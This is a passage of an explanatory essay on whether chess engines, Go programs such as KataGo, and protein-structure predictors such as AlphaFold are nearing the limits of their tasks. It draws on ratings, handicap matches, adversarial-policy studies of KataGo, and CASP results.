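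The calculation mixes the Swedish rating list of 1996 with a modern one, which is risky, as it is with any two pools of players. The direct match needs no such conversion, and its 941-point difference is very large for two programs on identical hardware. In an earlier experiment, hippke slowed Stockfish 8 to the speed of a 1997 home computer. Its estimated rating was still about 3000, higher than Kasparov's when he lost to a supercomputer that year.

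So more computing power alone would have taken the engines of the 1990s only part of the way to the strength of later ones. Rebel 6 gained less and less from each faster processor. That plateau was real, but it applied only to Rebel 6 and did not show how well a better program could play on the same machine.

### A perfect player's rating

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (August 2026), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, predicted that no player, human or machine, would ever exceed an Elo rating of 4000. He argues that chess is a draw, so a sufficiently strong player can always avoid losing, and he thinks players reach that strength at around 4000. The article includes a curve that levels off there, but the curve isn't evidence, because Friedel asked ChatGPT to draw it that way.

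If chess is a draw with perfect play, that would explain why ratings have a ceiling, but not why the ceiling is at 4000 rather than 3700 or 5000. A reader of the article recalls estimating 3800 around 2010, and now thinks 3700 more likely. The 3800 estimate was at least based on some data, because the reader extrapolated from how the share of draws between engines rose with their ratings and thinking time. But engines with the same weaknesses also draw often, and the extrapolation was made before engines used neural networks.

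We can use the formula for the gap to turn such guesses into claims about game results. Stockfish 18 is rated 3665 on the Computer Chess Index. If we assume that it never beats a perfect player, and that perfect play is worth 3700, Stockfish loses one game in ten to the perfect player and draws the rest. At 3800 it loses 37% of the games, and at 4000 about three-quarters. A rating of 4000 therefore seems high for games from balanced openings, although nobody can rule it out. Engines have already passed 4000 on other lists, including Banks's Fischer random ratings, where sixteen are above it.

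Another problem is that perfect players needn't all have the same rating. A perfect player that kept the draw without giving its opponents difficult positions would draw with many weaker opponents. Stockfish would beat those opponents and could easily end up with a higher rating. To get the highest possible rating, a perfect player would also need to know which positions its opponents find difficult, and that varies between opponents.

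Correspondence chess is probably the best available example of near-perfect play from the usual starting position. In the Lichess discussion *ELO rating*, one participant counts 126 draws and no decisive games in the final of the 33rd world championship, which began in 2022. Another says the final did have decisive results, but only because a player had died. Ten players shared the title. One participant argues that wins in the qualifying rounds prove that engines can still improve, and links to one of those games. Another checked it and found that the loser had played a move that even a weak version of Stockfish immediately rejects, so the mistake wasn't an engine's.

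This is good evidence that present engines, with days to think, can avoid losing to each other from the starting position, but it doesn't show that they could do so against every opponent. The finalists all consult much the same programs, so none would exploit a flaw that those programs share. A proof settled the same question for checkers, but chess has proofs only for endgames.

### Endgame tablebases

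An endgame tablebase lists the exact result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programs build it by working backwards from the end of the game, as in checkers. Chess tablebases now cover up to seven pieces, counting both kings, and the full set is 140 terabytes. Because we know perfect play in these endings, we can ask how much an engine gains from using the tables.

Stockfish used to gain modestly from endgame tables. In very fast games, versions 6 to 11 played about 15 points better with the full set of six-piece tables than without them. The gain fell to 7 points for version 12, the first with a neural network, and to 3 for version 15. Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* cites a later test in which two copies of version 17.1 played 50,000 games from unbalanced openings. The copy with the tables finished 1.3 points ahead, with a margin of error of 1.5, so perfect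 knowledge of these endings no longer helps the engine measurably.

That is a task limit in one part of the game, and we can check it against known answers. Stockfish may still play some of these endings imperfectly, because the test counts only mistakes that lose points in endings that actually arise, and by then the result is often clear anyway. The test also doesn't cover positions with many pieces. A participant in the Lichess discussion cites a calculation that the number of possible positions is largest with 26 pieces, far more than any tablebase covers. Any serious errors that remain are more likely to be in these crowded positions.

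### Positions that engines misjudge

Some errors follow from how engines save time. To be sure of finding a checkmate in five moves, a program that considers every possibility must look nine half-moves ahead. Each side usually has between 20 and 40 legal moves, so a full search can't get past a depth of eight or ten half-moves. Stockfish gets much further by ignoring most moves. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50, which comes to roughly 640 million positions. Considering even 20 moves each time would give a number with 66 digits.

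The drawback is that Stockfish sometimes skips the right move. According to the FAQ, it can overlook short checkmates that a much simpler program would find. With more time, Stockfish usually finds them because it returns to the moves it skipped.

Fortresses cause a different sort of error. In a fortress, the weaker side has fewer pieces but has arranged them so that the opponent can't break through. An engine that counts the extra pieces gives the stronger side an advantage. Looking further ahead doesn't correct this, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for fifty moves without anything changing, and each position still gets a good score. A human who understands why the defense holds can see at a glance that the game is a draw.

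Edwards won a game in this way before the neural networks arrived. The engines of the time recommended castling on move 21, which led to an ending with an extra pawn. He realised that his opponent could draw that ending by blocking the dark squares, so he chose a rook move that gave up the apparent advantage for an ending he could win. In a later game, in the championship final, he tried a slow four-step plan, hoping that its payoff was too many moves ahead for an engine to find. The first steps took him 37 moves. The next one would have required going more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw, so he had to give up the plan, and the game was drawn.

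Stockfish's developers say that version 18 recognises stalemates and judges fortresses much better than earlier versions, and that version 19 is stronger in positions where its second, smaller network used to perform poorly. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, so handling them better adds little to an engine's rating. But they show that engines that almost never lose can still misjudge a position, and that some of Stockfish's remaining room for improvement is in positions that seldom arise in rating matches.

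### Starting with fewer pieces

A June 2020 post in the forum thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* reports that the engine Komodo had just won all ten games of ten-minute chess against Hikaru Nakamura. A version of Komodo 500 rating points stronger would also have won all ten. According to the Stockfish FAQ, nobody could rate the engine on a human scale until a human had played it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

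Later the same year, Komodo won with two pawns missing, which was more informative because many weaker engines would presumably have failed to win. Testers could measure how far apart such engines are by removing more of each engine's pieces until the human starts to win.

Handicap games would measure a somewhat different skill, though. If you start without your queen, a perfect opponent wins whatever you do, so by the standard of perfect play all your moves are equally bad. Against a human, some moves are better than others because they set problems that people often get wrong. A strong engine that calculates only against the best replies may trade pieces to postpone its defeat, when it should keep the game complicated and wait for an error. An engine could therefore keep improving at handicap games after reaching perfect play in even ones.

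No amount of skill lets an engine with only a king beat a competent player who has all their pieces. Somewhere between a handicap of two pawns and one of every piece but the king, there must be a handicap that even the best possible engine can't overcome. In a review of hippke's experiments, the LessWrong user habryka asked for a measurement of how much material extra computing power can replace in chess and Go.

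## Go engines

Draws hide much of the recent progress in chess. Go games rarely end in a draw, so the ratings of Go engines should show any remaining progress more clearly. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

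In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a head start of four stones. Three years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one without a head start. AlphaGo searched possible future moves using neural networks trained partly on human games. Lee won the fourth game after losing the first three. According to Fortune's *korean player beats alphago* (2016), he said the program was not perfect, and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses.

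AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It learned only from games against itself and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. On its own scale, DeepMind rated that earlier version at 3739 and AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, at 4858. AlphaGo Zero passed the earlier version's rating after about three days of training and Master's after about three weeks, and it finished at 5185 on day 40. So it gained roughly 1,100 points between days 3 and 21, and about 330 in the next nineteen days.

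The best public record since then comes from KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that refines the same method. KataGo's notes give ratings for networks saved during its run from December 2019 to June 2020. The table shows the strongest network listed at each date.

| Days of self-play | Rating | Points gained per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 512 | |
| 15.5 | 959 | 56 |
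| 38.5 | 1293 | 15 |
| 64.5 | 1524 | 9 |
| 96 | 1619 | 3 |
| 117 | 1687 | 3 |
| 145.5 | 1690 | 0.1 |
| 157 | 1919 | 20 |

For a month after day 117, the networks hardly improved, although about 46 graphics cards kept running and the developers experimented with outside data. Then the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples changes the network. A high rate helps a network learn quickly but makes fine adjustments difficult. The best network's rating then rose 229 points in under two weeks, and KataGo's notes attribute the large gains to the lower rate. Lowering the rate is a known technique that developers usually save for late in a run, so the flat month was partly their own choice, but it would have looked like a convincing plateau to anyone who saw only the ratings.

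Volunteers have supplied the computing power for a new KataGo training run since November 2020. The run had produced 59.7 million training games as of KataGo's April 2024 count and 106.3 million by autumn 2026. *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (lightvector and ez4u) lists a rating of 13,227 for an early 40-block network from this run (blocks are groups of layers). A later 18-block network, trained on about twice as much data, had a rating of 13,489. The gain of about 260 points is approximate because the two ratings come from different dates and all the ratings shift as new games come in.

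Much of the progress in this run came from new network designs. In the same forum thread, Vargo reports that an 18-block network beat an older 60-block one by 43 games to 7 when both had one second per move, a lead of about 315 Elo points. KataGo's training site introduced a larger 28-block design in 2024. In March 2026 it added a strong network that an outside researcher had trained mostly on KataGo's existing public data with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network after each batch of data). Since most of the data were old, this gain points to a method limit.

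In July 2026 KataGo began supporting transformers, the type of network behind language models, and its developers described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. In September the developers added that the new networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems. So gains shrink while the design stays the same, but new designs have repeatedly brought further gains. It is harder to tell whether each new design brings a smaller gain than the last, because the rating graph on KataGo's site gives every network the same number of visits (a visit is one step of the search, usually the evaluation of one new position). Larger networks need more computing power per visit, so this comparison favors them.

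### Why the rating scales don't match

According to KataGo's site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only each other. If a new network learns to exploit a mistake that all its predecessors make, it beats them often and gains many points, even though the trick is useless against a program that doesn't make the mistake. A weakness that every network shares doesn't lower any of their ratings. According to KataGo's notes on the 2020 run, when two networks are 400 points apart, the stronger one may not win exactly the ten games per loss that the rating formula predicts.

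Ratings can also drift when the opponents change. Programs play each other on CGOS, an internet server that Hiroshi Yamashita maintains. In a discussion that began with Yamashita's *CGOS source on github* (2021), Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, says he reconnected his program after about three years, with the same network and hardware. Its new rating was 3618, down from 4065.

Coulom's tentative explanation is that many medium-strength programs, which had stood between the neural networks and the much weaker GNU Go, had left the pool. Suppose the medium programs won ten games for each loss to GNU Go, and the neural networks won ten for each loss to the medium programs. The Elo formula adds the two gaps and predicts that the networks win a hundred games for each loss to GNU Go. If they win only thirty, the networks' ratings fall once the medium programs leave and the networks play GNU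 Go directly.

Go also has positions in which a strong program may play far worse than its rating suggests. One is the ladder, a chase across the board whose outcome may depend on a single stone on the far side. Coulom found that Crazy Stone, with only 15 steps of search per move, beat a strong version of Leela Zero (a volunteer project modelled on AlphaGo Zero) twice through nearly the same ladder. Wu describes a similar problem with a sharp opening called the flying dagger. Between some pairs of programs, perhaps 30% of games enter it, and the same side runs into the same blind spot each time. A few such positions can produce rock-paper-scissors cycles among programs, which a single rating for each program cannot describe correctly.

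AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185, a KataGo network's 13,489 and a human professional's rating are on different scales, so subtracting one from another doesn't measure a difference in strength. Even KataGo's two scales differ by thousands of points. Only games between the players can connect these scales, and humans and top engines seldom play serious games against each other.

### Half a point for White

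Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called komi. Komi is commonly 7.5 points, and the half point makes a draw impossible because scores on the board are whole numbers. CGOS now uses a komi of 7.0 and counts draws.

Nobody has proved what komi is fair on the full board. If it's exactly 7 and the players use 7.5, White wins every game between two perfect players by half a point. Against an engine, a perfect player would then win every game as White, but would win as Black only when the engine made a mistake that changed the result. If this happens in a share q of its games as Black, and the players take each colour equally often, the perfect player's average score is (1 + q)/2. This gives the same formula for the rating gap as in chess, although q there was the share of all games that the engine lost.

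Go ratings also bunch together near perfect play, even if every game has a winner. If two nearly perfect engines alternated colours, the same colour would win almost every game and the match would end level. Their ratings would be equal, and only a breakdown of results by colour would show why.

However, q probably falls more slowly in Go than in chess. A small mistake in a balanced chess position usually leaves it drawn. In Go, when perfect play wins by half a point, a one-point mistake changes the result unless the opponent gives the point back.

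Results on the full board suggest that such mistakes are still common at short thinking times. PC_Screen, another contributor to the thread on KataGo's networks, played a newer 18-block network against the best 40-block one with one second per move and a komi of 7.0. The 18-block network won 58 games, lost 28 and drew 14. According to KataGo's site, doubling a network's speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 rating points, which corresponds to winning 70 to 81% of games. When Stockfish 14 had two seconds against one, 84% of the games were drawn and the extra time added 38 points. The ratings come from different pools, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

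On the small 9×9 board, KataGo looks much more like a chess engine. In May 2020 it topped the CGOS 9×9 list. Against its strongest opponents it won nearly half the games, lost one and drew the rest. A more aggressive version won more than half but also lost a few more. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines thought to be drawn have remained so after much more analysis, though some variations changed a lot.

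Even on 9×9 boards, unusual positions left room for improvement. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained partly on games that KataGo had won or lost against other versions of itself. In some fast tests from varied openings, it was as much as 200 rating points stronger than the main networks. Play from the usual openings is probably close to the task's limit, but the network hadn't learned everything about the rest of the game.

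### KataGo against an exact solver

Late in a game of Go, the board often splits into separate areas. A solver can then work out each area's value and combine these values to find the best move exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 difficult endgame problems. In each one, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play.

The two KataGo networks tested had ratings of 13,489 and 7,098. With 100 visits per move, the stronger network found a winning move in 74% of the problems and the weaker one in 44%.

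The weak network solved steadily more of these problems with more search, but still only about 60% with 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate first rose with more search and then fell. In one problem, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with further search. In another, nearly all the search after 25,600 visits went to a losing move, and KataGo never evaluated the correct move as winning.

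Husna and Müller also had KataGo play the solver from easier positions that were theoretically won. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of them. Many of its mistakes involved long corridors of similar value, where the network often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

The 22 problems are deliberately hard and the margins are tiny, so these results don't show how often KataGo goes wrong in ordinary games. But in these positions the best result is known and both sides can see the whole board. A solver running on a single processor core finds the winning moves that KataGo misses, so the limit here is KataGo's method.

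### Handicap stones

Go also has an older measure of strength than Elo ratings, the handicap. A weaker player may place several stones on the board before the stronger one moves, traditionally one for each rank of difference. The number of stones a player can overcome is a better measure of the quality of play than a long series of wins.

Professionals had a rough idea of their distance from perfect play long before AlphaGo. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a forum post, cites Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, in which most estimates put a perfect player ("God") three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly said he wouldn't bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap. The two numbers are compatible, since three stones would make the game fair and the fourth would be for safety.

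Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in July 2026. Before the match, he said that humans cannot beat AI in an even game and that he would have the advantage with three handicap stones (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He took two, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

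Shin lost the first game. KataGo's unfamiliar second move made his month of preparation useless, and he resigned when he was nearly 29 points behind. In the second game he steered into a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The match conditions favored Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Three games are also too few to establish the right handicap, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones. The fair handicap under these conditions is probably two or three stones.

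Programs therefore went from receiving four stones in 2013 to playing top humans on even terms in 2016, and then took ten years to reach the point of giving two or three. Progress appears to have slowed markedly, partly because human players also improved. The professional commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult for them if they had not spent the decade learning from AI. Measured against 2016's players, the engines' gain may be a stone or so larger.

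The match also shows how a small lead in stones can correspond to a very large lead in Elo. Broadcast estimates, which are based on both sides playing equally well, gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. The Elo formula predicts the same chance for a player rated about 800 points higher. Two stones are therefore worth hundreds of rating points between equal engines, and an engine only a few stones better than a human can win practically every even game between them.

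If a perfect player could give top professionals three or four stones, and KataGo can give them two or three, the remaining headroom would be about one stone, perhaps two. The older figure may easily have been too low, because it was a guess by people who had never seen anyone play much better than they did. But Shin is presumably stronger than the professionals of 2005, so the same perfect player would give him fewer stones.

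As in chess games with missing pieces, a perfect player isn't necessarily the best handicap player. In *3 stones handicap against AI*, the forum user Uberdude (2019) expects that an AI trained to provoke typical human mistakes could give more stones than a perfect player, and suggests that professionals may be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A version that did might give him more stones without being closer to perfect play.

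### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Ratings and handicap games don't measure how an engine would do against its worst-case opponent. Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when it used some search. A later version could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

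The adversary's main strategy is to let KataGo surround a few of the adversary's stones with a large circular group, then gradually surround that group from outside. KataGo evaluates the group as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board at once. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

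The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. So the adversary isn't a good Go player in any ordinary sense, and adding it to KataGo's rating pool would produce meaningless ratings.

KataGo was highly exploitable, in the poker sense, even when its Elo rating was far above any human's. The poker method CFR+ reduces exploitability, but KataGo's self-play only trains it to do well against opponents like itself, which seldom build the dangerous rings of stones.

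KataGo's developer began adding hand-written positions from these attacks to the training data in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) retrained the adversary against the December 2023 network. The retrained adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. They also found a different weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. According to their project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

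In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which builds a larger and more oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The win rate had been much higher against the original, undefended network, so the extra training made the attack harder, but it didn't remove the underlying mistake. The positions are still easy for a human to play correctly.

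They also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. All the vulnerable programs they had studied used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played just below superhuman level, with an estimated rating of 3877 on the scale for human professionals, and still lost consistently to a retrained version of the attack. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 is therefore unlikely to have solved the problem by itself.

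These errors don't explain why KataGo's ratings rise more slowly than they did, because the rings hardly ever occur in games between its own networks, and correcting the errors would barely change the ratings. But the errors do mean that the slowdown isn't evidence that KataGo is close to perfect play, or to the best play any machine could manage. KataGo sees every stone on the board but misses a move that a human can find. Changes to the training procedure also raised the ratings in the 2020 run and again in 2026, so the method accounts for at least part of the slowdown. It isn't clear from this evidence how much of the rest comes from the game.

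## Protein structure prediction

A protein structure prediction program may not have enough data to work out a protein's shape, and the reference answer comes from a laboratory experiment, which has errors of its own. In contrast, chess and Go programs have complete information about the board, and the rules decide who has won.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, or residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that the protein's function depends on. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle and has a pocket for the iron-containing molecule that the oxygen binds to. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that determining a shape by experiment is expensive. Researchers conventionally crystallise the protein and analyse how X-rays scatter off the crystal. A program that could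 compute the shape from the amino acid sequence would save much of that work.

### CASP and its score

Research groups have tested their programs every two years since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Participants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet made public, and independent assessors compare the submitted models with the experimental results. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), who organise CASP, report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 110 groups made more than 128,000 submissions in the 2024 round, CASP16.

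The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted backbone over the experimental one and work out what percentage of the residues lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* sets out:

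GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 60% of the residues are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the model scores 85. A residue 0.9 Å out of place counts the same as one placed exactly right, so a model can score 100 and still contain errors. The score also leaves out the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often take part in the protein's chemical reactions.

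### The scores before and after AlphaFold 2

In 2014 even good programs often got little more than the overall shape right. Two of the ten best automatic servers that year averaged 0.54 on another measure, the TM-score, according to *A large-scale conformation sampling and evaluation server for protein tertiary structure prediction*. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means the model has the right fold. CASP describes 2018 as the first round in which programs got the folds of most proteins right. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold won that round.

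AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020 and lifted the median GDT_TS above 90. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts the accuracy of earlier systems at 60% at most. Scores improved only slightly in 2022 and almost not at all in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 came out during the 2024 round and many groups used it.

These medians use the best model that any group submitted for each protein, which the assessors could pick only after seeing the answers, so they are a little higher than a user of any one program can expect. They also hide some of the progress on difficult proteins. In 2024 AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 had the same median, but AlphaFold 2 scored more than ten points lower on seven targets, three of them from viruses. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the correct fold for every target.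 Large proteins are still difficult. Of the 21 cases in which the best model scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

### How much error remains

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that predictions for most single proteins agree with experiment about as closely as they can, because the experimental structures are uncertain too. Neighbouring molecules in a crystal press on a protein, so the same protein can have slightly different shapes in two kinds of crystal. Proteins also move. In the 2024 round, the assessors split some proteins into parts for scoring and found that nearly all the joints between the parts were probably flexible. The experimental structures also contain mistakes. In the same round, comparisons with computed models led an assessor to suggest improvements to three of them.

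All this makes a ceiling below 100 very likely, but the flat scores don't show that programs have reached it. Most groups in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, so a limit of AlphaFold would have produced flat scores too. To tell these two explanations apart, we need to know how much two good experiments on the same protein differ.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions and published structures with electron density maps, which show where the atoms sit in a crystal. They computed the maps for 102 crystals without using the published structures, so that mistakes in those structures could not count against AlphaFold. They did use AlphaFold predictions to compute the maps, which would favour AlphaFold if it made any difference. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared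 with 0.86 for the published structures.

That gap exaggerates AlphaFold's errors, because researchers build each published structure to fit the data from one crystal. A fairer comparison is with the difference between high-resolution structures of the same protein in two crystal forms.

| | AlphaFold prediction and published structure | Same protein in two crystal forms |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
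| The same after correcting for large-scale distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly contradict the experimental data | 7% | 2% |

Over short distances, AlphaFold's backbones are about as accurate as those from a second crystal would be. Most of the remaining backbone error is a slight bending of the whole molecule, or a part of it at the wrong angle. The side chains have more room for improvement, since they contradict the data more than three times as often as those from another crystal form. These errors also affect residues biologists care about. The publications on these structures discuss 733 residues by name, and AlphaFold got the side chains of 53 of them clearly wrong, again 7%.

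GDT_TS captures little of this because it ignores side chains and gives the same score whether a residue's error is 0.9 or 0.3 Å. The plateau in single-protein scores is therefore partly a limit of the task, since two experimental structures of the same protein wouldn't agree perfectly either, and partly a limit of the metric. The comparison predates AlphaFold 3, which may have removed some of the errors.

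For many purposes the remaining errors don't matter. Crystallographers often need a rough model of a protein to interpret their X-ray data, usually one accurate to within about 1.5 Å. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 structures for which the original researchers had needed extra experiments, probably because they lacked a good enough model. AlphaFold's predictions worked for 208 of them. Feeding the partly interpreted data back into AlphaFold then reduced its median error from 1.0 to 0.7 Å, according to *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*. The same program could therefore do better with more information, though this information came from measuring the structure it was predicting.

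### Dependence on related sequences

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with similar ones from other organisms, lined up residue by residue in a multiple sequence alignment. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over the course of evolution. If a mutation makes one of them larger, for example, the protein may no longer fold properly unless the other becomes smaller. When many related proteins show such paired changes at two positions, those positions are probably close to each other in space. With enough of these clues, a neural network can infer the protein's shape.

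Better alignments still improve predictions. In 2024 the best single entry for both individual proteins and complexes was Yang-Server, an automatic system that ran AlphaFold on more carefully built alignments. It slightly outperformed the public AlphaFold 3 server. Since the underlying networks were much the same, a lack of information must have partly limited the standard version. This should affect single proteins with few known relatives most. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a minor effect of alignment size, but hardly any of their targets had small alignments.

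Antibodies show the problem more clearly. An antibody attaches to a foreign molecule, its antigen, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. The immune system develops a new antibody within weeks, so the two surfaces have no long history of evolving together, and an alignment gives no clues about where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, especially those with antibodies. Each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of these.

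*Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two ways researchers have tried to get around the missing clues. One is to generate a large number of candidate structures and pick the most plausible. The other, introduced in AlphaFold 3, is to alter the network to make it less dependent on paired changes. In CASP16, a group called kozakovvajda combined AlphaFold with an older program that uses physics to fit molecules together. The group did unusually well but still scored poorly on three of the eight antibody targets. It isn't clear how much of the group's success came from the physics and how much from trying many candidates.

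Either way, a different method got more out of the same sequences, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Proteins fold and antibodies bind through physical forces, so in principle the sequences and their surroundings determine the result, and a good enough simulation could predict it without related sequences. A lack of related sequences therefore creates an information limit only for programs that rely on them as a shortcut.

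Some proteins have no single shape to predict. AlphaFold assigns very high confidence to only 36% of the residues in human proteins, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Terwilliger and colleagues note that many of the low-confidence human regions are probably disordered, meaning they never settle into a fixed shape. No amount of data would yield a single correct structure for a disordered region.

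### The harder questions

CASP shifted its focus as single proteins became easy to predict. CASP (2026) says that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau" and that the 2026 round, CASP17, would concentrate on areas where deep learning has yet to deliver. CASP17 kept single proteins only in difficult cases, such as very large proteins and those with few known relatives. The 2024 results showed room for improvement in the other categories.

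Predictions of complexes of several proteins also became much more accurate in 2022, when groups began applying AlphaFold's methods to them. These predictions are scored on how well the predicted contacts between the proteins match the real ones. If a model finds 80% of the real contacts, and 80% of its predicted contacts are real, it scores 0.8. The average and median scores in 2024 were both about 0.8, a little better than in 2022, but the targets may have been easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have no figure for the highest score that experimental error allows, though they think it is above 0.8.

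AlphaFold 3 made its clearest gains on ligands, the small molecules, including most drugs, that bind to proteins. It placed them more accurately than every participating group, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want 1 Å, which AlphaFold 3 achieved about half the time. Most of its failures were avoidable, since another group had usually placed the same molecule accurately. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and many of the compounds resembled ones in public databases, and accuracy falls sharply for new combinations of protein and ligand.

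Predicting how strongly each molecule binds went much worse. The best result was a Kendall correlation of 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs of compounds were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave the participants the experimental structures and let them try again, but the predictions did not improve, so errors in the predicted structures had not been limiting their accuracy.

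For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, deep learning did no better than older methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless researchers already knew a related structure. The programs usually got the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks right but missed the unusual ones. In one example, the closest model reproduced none of the six unusual pairings found by experiment. RNA may be inherently harder to predict, but the organisers think a lack of training examples is more likely the main reason. The public archive of structures added only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024.

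Molecules that switch between several shapes are also hard to predict. CASP16 had ten such targets, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of those five included accurate models of a previously unknown shape. A related task was to predict where water and ions gather around an RNA molecule. Two laboratories had measured this independently, and the assessors used the agreement between their results to estimate the best possible score. All 18 submissions fell well short of that estimate, though some of the gap may come from differences between the simulated and real conditions.

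CASP17's rankings came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines and chooses among their results. That approach makes sense after CASP16, where different groups often produced the best models for different targets. Mao and Yang give places but no scores, so their report doesn't show whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

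More data may help in some categories. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands in five years. AlphaFold itself may improve more slowly because, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, Google has broken up the team and moved some of its members to work on its Gemini models. Other developers are continuing this work. Biohub (2026), the developer of ESMFold2, claims that the model leads standard tests on interactions between proteins, including antibodies and antigens. ESMFold2 gets its information about sequences from a protein language model, and models of that kind have also plateaued.

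### When larger protein models do worse

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences in much the same way as chatbots learn from text. During training, the model has to guess hidden residues, or the next residue in a chain. Afterwards it can give a probability for each of the 20 amino acids at any position. Researchers use these probabilities to predict whether a mutation will damage the protein:

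mutation score = log p(new residue) − log p(natural residue)

A strongly negative score means the model predicts that the mutation will be harmful. ProteinGym, the main benchmark for these predictions, covers 217 sets of laboratory experiments and millions of mutated sequences, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). It measures how well the model's ranking of the mutations matches the ranking from the experiments. A perfect match scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.

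At first, larger models did better. *RITA* (2022) found that accuracy on an earlier version of ProteinGym rose with model size, up to its largest model.

In the same year, Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for *ProGen2*. They were already arguing that developers needed to pay more attention to which sequences they trained on.

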